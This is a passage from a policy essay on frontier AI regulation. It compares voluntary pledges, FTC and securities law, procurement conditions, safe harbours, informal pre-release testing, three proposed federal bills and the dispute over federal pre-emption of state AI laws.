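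Officials also have to enforce the law, as New York City's barely enforced hiring rule shows. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a federal proposal to stop dangerous models before release would be only as binding as the agency's capacity allowed. An understaffed agency would have to choose between delaying every release and approving models it had not properly examined.

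Defenders of mandates can accept all of this and still prefer mandates to pledges. If a pledge fails, its critics can only ask the company for another one, whereas a legislature can amend a bad rule or fund a weak agency, and everyone can see that the legal duty exists in the meantime.

### Routes between pledge and law

Governments have several ways to give a promise legal weight without writing a detailed standard. One is a code of practice like the EU's, which companies sign voluntarily because it makes compliance with the binding AI Act easier to prove. The EU can also revise the Code's details faster than it could amend the Act.

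Consumer law can also hold developers to their public statements. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which include misleading statements that matter to consumers. If a developer falsely advertised that an independent auditor had checked its controls, the FTC could bring a case even if no law required the audit.

The FTC has started to investigate frontier developers. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and Axios reported later that month that it had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC has not accused either company of deception.

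Deception law has two important limits here. It punishes misleading statements, so a company that openly withdraws a promise, as Anthropic did, is in a much stronger position than one that quietly ignores it. The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, so it first obtains an order and then seeks penalties if the company breaks it. This process can be slow by the standards of AI. Facebook accepted such an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion for violating it in 2019.

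Securities law may fill part of the gap as developers sell shares to the public. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Shareholders could sue a company whose prospectus described its safeguards misleadingly, but their claims would be over the share price, not the danger to everyone else.

Governments can also set conditions when they buy AI. A federal agency might buy chatbots only from developers whose auditor has finished a report within the past year. The contract would include this condition, and a developer that knowingly lied about meeting it could owe three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act.

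But procurement conditions affect only companies that want government contracts, and a government can use them to demand fewer limits on AI as well as more. In early 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its restrictions on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

A safe harbour offers legal protection in return for good practice. Since 2018, an Ohio law has given companies a defence against some data breach lawsuits if they followed a recognised cybersecurity framework. An AI version could protect developers that had passed a thorough audit. This would encourage voluntary audits and let companies know in advance what standard they would be held to. But a developer might do only the minimum needed for protection and ignore risks the audit didn't cover. The Institute for Security and Technology therefore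 wants liability for severe harms with no blanket safe harbour, but acknowledges that its blueprint does not yet provide a workable standard. A narrower version could reduce damages for audited risks while leaving developers fully liable for any risk they knew about and hid.

### Approval without a statute

No federal statute requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. Since 2024, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its predecessor have tested some models before release under voluntary agreements. The administration's interest grew after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities, in April 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" among officials who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI.

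The result looks increasingly like an informal licence. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Publicly, the administration still prefers working with companies to regulating them, and the Vice President praised that preference on the day of the accord (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

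Under this arrangement, officials can respond to a new capability within days, use classified knowledge and adapt their tests to each model. They also have leverage, since the Force's vice chair, Emil Michael, has threatened uncooperative companies with export controls. But a new president could end the practice in a day, and developers have no published criteria to meet and no clear right of appeal. The public also cannot tell whether officials held back a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked the company.

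### The three federal bills

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to replace this arrangement. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would allow the government to block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
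| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standard | Government approval | Government safety standards; the Commerce Secretary can block a release |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the House draft on licensed auditors. The full draft was never introduced, but on 23 July Trahan, the Republican Jay Obernolte and four others introduced its frontier oversight section as a separate bill, as *Congress moves at tech pace* recounts. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised version.

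The bill's supporters see the lack of fixed standards as a strength. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argued that a competitive market of accountable verifiers will work, unlike perfect rules frozen in place. The technology industry group NetChoice objected that the audits and data-sharing in the June draft, on which the bill builds, could expose trade secrets (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). The harder problem is that a verifier without a standard has to decide for itself what level of safety is enough.

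Under the MONITOR Act, by contrast, a developer would have to show that a model is acceptable before releasing it, much as drug companies must. The approval process would also give developers a written rule they could perhaps challenge in court, which they lack today. Its success would depend heavily on the regulator's capacity, and a slow regulator would hurt small developers most because they have the least money to cover a delay.

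The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. When its sponsors published their outline, Jacobs said, "No industry gets to police itself" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). According to Hashim and colleagues, evaluators would test models before a company uses them internally as well as before release, so the bill would cover the unreleased models that California's publication rules miss. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. CAISI could also require a company to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", which might let CAISI forbid fully automated AI research.

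When government staff do the testing, developers can't choose their examiner. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks this could also be faster than building a private industry of assessors, because there are only about five frontier developers. But most of the bill would take effect only 18 months after it passed. If it passed in March 2027, it would apply in full from September 2028, though emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost at once.

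The SAFE AI Act is also only a discussion draft, which its sponsors released on 2 December (Targeted News Service). None of the proposals is likely to pass before this Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors would then have to start again. Democrats will have more power in the next Congress, but President Trump opposes such legislation and could veto it.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. The draft would also displace some state laws, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthropic calls its proposals sensible policies that it has advocated openly since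 June. A narrow power does protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The main difficulty is the word "imminent", because officials could seldom show that an unreleased model was about to cause a catastrophe.

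### The dispute over pre-emption

Congress has been divided since 2025 over pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law. That summer, the Senate passed a budget bill after removing a moratorium on state AI laws from it (MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025)). In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against "onerous and excessive" state rules, and in March 2026 the White House sent Congress its recommendations for a national framework. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but the Justice Department can challenge state statutes in court. KPMG said in August that it was unclear whether the federal government would challenge the frontier laws of California, New York or Illinois.

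The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, proposed in June, would override state laws on AI model development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Bullock called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but concluded that it would do more harm than good as written because its pre-emption was so broad. Six months later, none of the three main bills overrides stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable.

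The best argument for pre-emption is that developers release one model to the whole country, so if California sets the strictest rule, it in effect regulates users in Texas, who cannot vote for its legislature. Federal officials also have classified information and can negotiate with other governments. If 50 states each required their own evaluators and reports, safety staff would spend much of their time explaining the same tests to different officials.

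Supporters of state laws can point out that only the states have acted. If Congress blocked these laws and its own three-year scheme then expired or went unfunded, developers would have fewer duties than before. States can also try different designs. Illinois is about to test yearly audits, and California is considering assigned evaluators, so Congress may soon have evidence about both.

The three state laws are also less of a patchwork than the argument for pre-emption implies, since one well-written framework could satisfy all three. That would change if California passed the ASSURE Act and Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, because a developer would have state and federal evaluators working inside it at the same time.

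Congress could avoid most of this duplication without preventing states from being stricter. California's law already allows this for incident reports. A similar clause for audits would let a developer submit one evaluation to both governments, and a state that wanted an extra test would pay only for that test.
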